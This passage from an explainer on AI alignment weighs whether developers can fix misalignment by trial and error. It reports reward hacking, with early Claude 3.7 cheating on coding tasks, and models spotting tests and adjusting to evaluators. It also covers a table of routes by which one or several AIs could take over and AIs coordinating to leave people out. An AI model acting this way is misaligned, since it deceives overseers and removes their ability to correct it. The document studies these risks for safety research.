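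Yudkowsky answers that a gradual process can still be too fast. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. Its generals expected a German attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops. The German army crossed the border one battalion after another in 1940, but it got through too quickly for France to respond.

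Whether a step must be right the first time depends on how much AI changes while developers find and correct a fault. If that takes six months and some measure of ability doubles every year, the systems in use at the end are about 1.4 times as capable by that measure as those at the start. If ability doubles every two months, they are eight times as capable, and the correction may no longer suit them.

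Christiano conceded in 2022 that AI might go from having a large impact to transforming the world within months, and that a takeover could look like an abrupt coup. He also expected that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment. If so, ordinary commercial failures would not force them to solve it in time.

### Raising the stakes in stages

Developers could try to keep the low-stakes condition true for as long as possible by giving AI systems more responsibility in small steps, much as a canary release reaches a few users first. An AI might manage a small budget, then a larger one. But as in the example of the billion dollars, someone who would steal only sums above a million dollars would pass every test with a smaller amount.

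Limiting how much each update may change a model's behaviour protects against accidental drift. It has a similar weakness, though, because two models can act alike in almost every situation and still differ in a critical one.

Carlsmith suggests limiting AI systems' power as well as shaping their behaviour. If no AI is ever able to take over, people don't have to rely on AIs choosing not to. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could become able to take over.

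| Route to control | Can people keep AI from having this option? | What disaster would then require |
|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Plausibly, if the rest of the world stays strong compared with each AI | This AI tries |
| Several AIs acting together | Harder, because people may need AIs to restrain other AIs | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Several AIs seeking power separately within a short time | Harder still, because cutting communication between them isn't enough | All of them try at about the same time |
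| Several AIs seeking power separately over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with each case as it arises | All of them try, and people fail to correct enough cases |

In the table, a critical try looks less like a single moment. The table also shows that using one AI to guard against another makes it harder for either to take over alone, but leaves the user more dependent on the two not working together. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate with one another and leave people out. Carlsmith thinks that preventing coordination may work for systems only somewhat more capable than people, but doubts that it would for much stronger ones.

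### Bumpers

The most detailed plan for learning by trial and error is Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the alignment researcher Sam Bowman. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to get it right deliberately, and proposes to catch and correct their mistakes instead:

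1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless with the methods they already have.
2. They audit it at several points during this training. They examine its internal workings and try to provoke bad behaviour, among other methods.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the likely cause, such as a badly designed reward.
4. They go back to an earlier point in the training, change what seems to have caused the problem, and try again.
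5. When no warning signs remain, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. A new warning sign sends them back to look for its cause.

This improvement loop with rollback works only if it reaches a model with no warning signs after a reasonably small number of attempts, and if that model is aligned. Bowman thinks both are likely for AI at about the level of human experts. He reports that Anthropic found signs that early versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

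Retraining after each failed audit has the same weakness as reusing test questions, because it selects slightly for models that the audits can't catch. Suppose that aligned models always pass, that each retraining is a fresh attempt, and that the developers release the first model to pass. The table shows the chance that the released model is misaligned.

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | With one audit that misses 5% of misaligned models | With six independent audits that each miss 30% |
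|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.07% |
| 5% | 49% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 83% | 6.7% |

Several mediocre audits are much better than one good one if their blind spots are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful, because AI judges from different model families accepted many of the same wrong answers in the experiments described earlier. A long run of failures is also a bad sign, because it suggests that training rarely produces an aligned model. Bowman thinks that a developer with excellent and varied audits might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times, but that a handful of repetitions could be too many with only two or three kinds of audit.

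He proposes testing the audits by having researchers deliberately train a misaligned model that is hard to detect. If the audits fail to detect it, they need work. Detecting it is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Bowman expects the approach to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. He hopes that by then trustworthy human-level models will be doing much of the safety research. That moves the critical step earlier, to when people begin to rely on those models' work. One commenter on *Irretrievability* thinks most of the problem lies there, and notes that several moments could count as the first critical try if people hand alignment research over to AI.

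*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (Harms, 2025) considers a similar process under very favourable conditions, with thousands of copies of a roughly human-level AI reasoning in readable language under constant, expert supervision. The AI is already mostly corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, and the developers try to make it fully so. Max Harms gives a sudden jump in ability a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception 50%, and confusion about what corrigibility really is 70%. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms offers the numbers as thinking aloud, and the result is very sensitive to them. Halving each risk would raise the chance of success to 43%.

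Harms and Wentworth agree that the plan would probably fail, but Harms doesn't think failure is certain. He compares the AI to a student who keeps passing harder algebra tests. No single test proves the student understands algebra, but at some point it becomes reasonable to believe it. Wentworth replies that people who measure something easy in place of something hard are usually wrong about how the two are connected. For example, training an AI to report its own hidden flaws rewards reports that sound like the result of an honest search, whether or not any search took place.

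### The facts in dispute

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that an extremely powerful misaligned AI would leave people with little control over the future. They disagree about whether such a system would appear while the rest of the world had nothing comparable to oppose it. Current agents can do harm outside their tasks, as they did in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The damage was small and people could investigate it afterwards, so it was the kind of failure Carlsmith says developers can still learn from. The incident is poor evidence about what more capable agents would do, or whether people could stop them.

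The evidence on speed has moved towards Yudkowsky's view. Claude's rapid gains in Anthropic's test of speeding up training code are one sign, although they concern a single narrow skill. Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, has also become much more alarmed. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano, in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, described AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months.

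Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's estimate for the coming year. Both figures are one expert's judgments. They are consistent with his reply to Yudkowsky, because someone can believe that experiments teach a great deal about alignment and still doubt there is time to run enough of them.

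It is less clear how well good behaviour carries over to new conditions. The research agent AIDE², which improved under hidden grading, also produced fewer misleading results on an unrelated task. But a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after reading its own notes on fixing bugs, which is a small change in circumstances compared with gaining the ability to overpower people. Neither system could take over, and nobody can safely test the claim directly.

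The evidence on detection is also mixed. Bowman wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because developers may never learn about a fault that every test misses. More recently, Gibbs reports Christiano's view that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. If that becomes more common, each passed audit will be weaker evidence, and the case for bumpers will depend more on methods that examine a model's internal workings.

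The remaining question is whether people could slow down after seeing a warning. Yudkowsky thinks even an agreement among all the leading developers would only postpone the danger, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. Christiano now wants companies to stop training larger and more capable models until they have better ways of slowing down later. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said in Toronto. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that a company can pause briefly on its own, but competition limits how long. One of the outcomes Christiano fears most is that the United States decides further development is unsafe only after a rival country has obtained the key technology. The United States would then have to choose between continuing work it considers dangerous and stopping while the rival continues.
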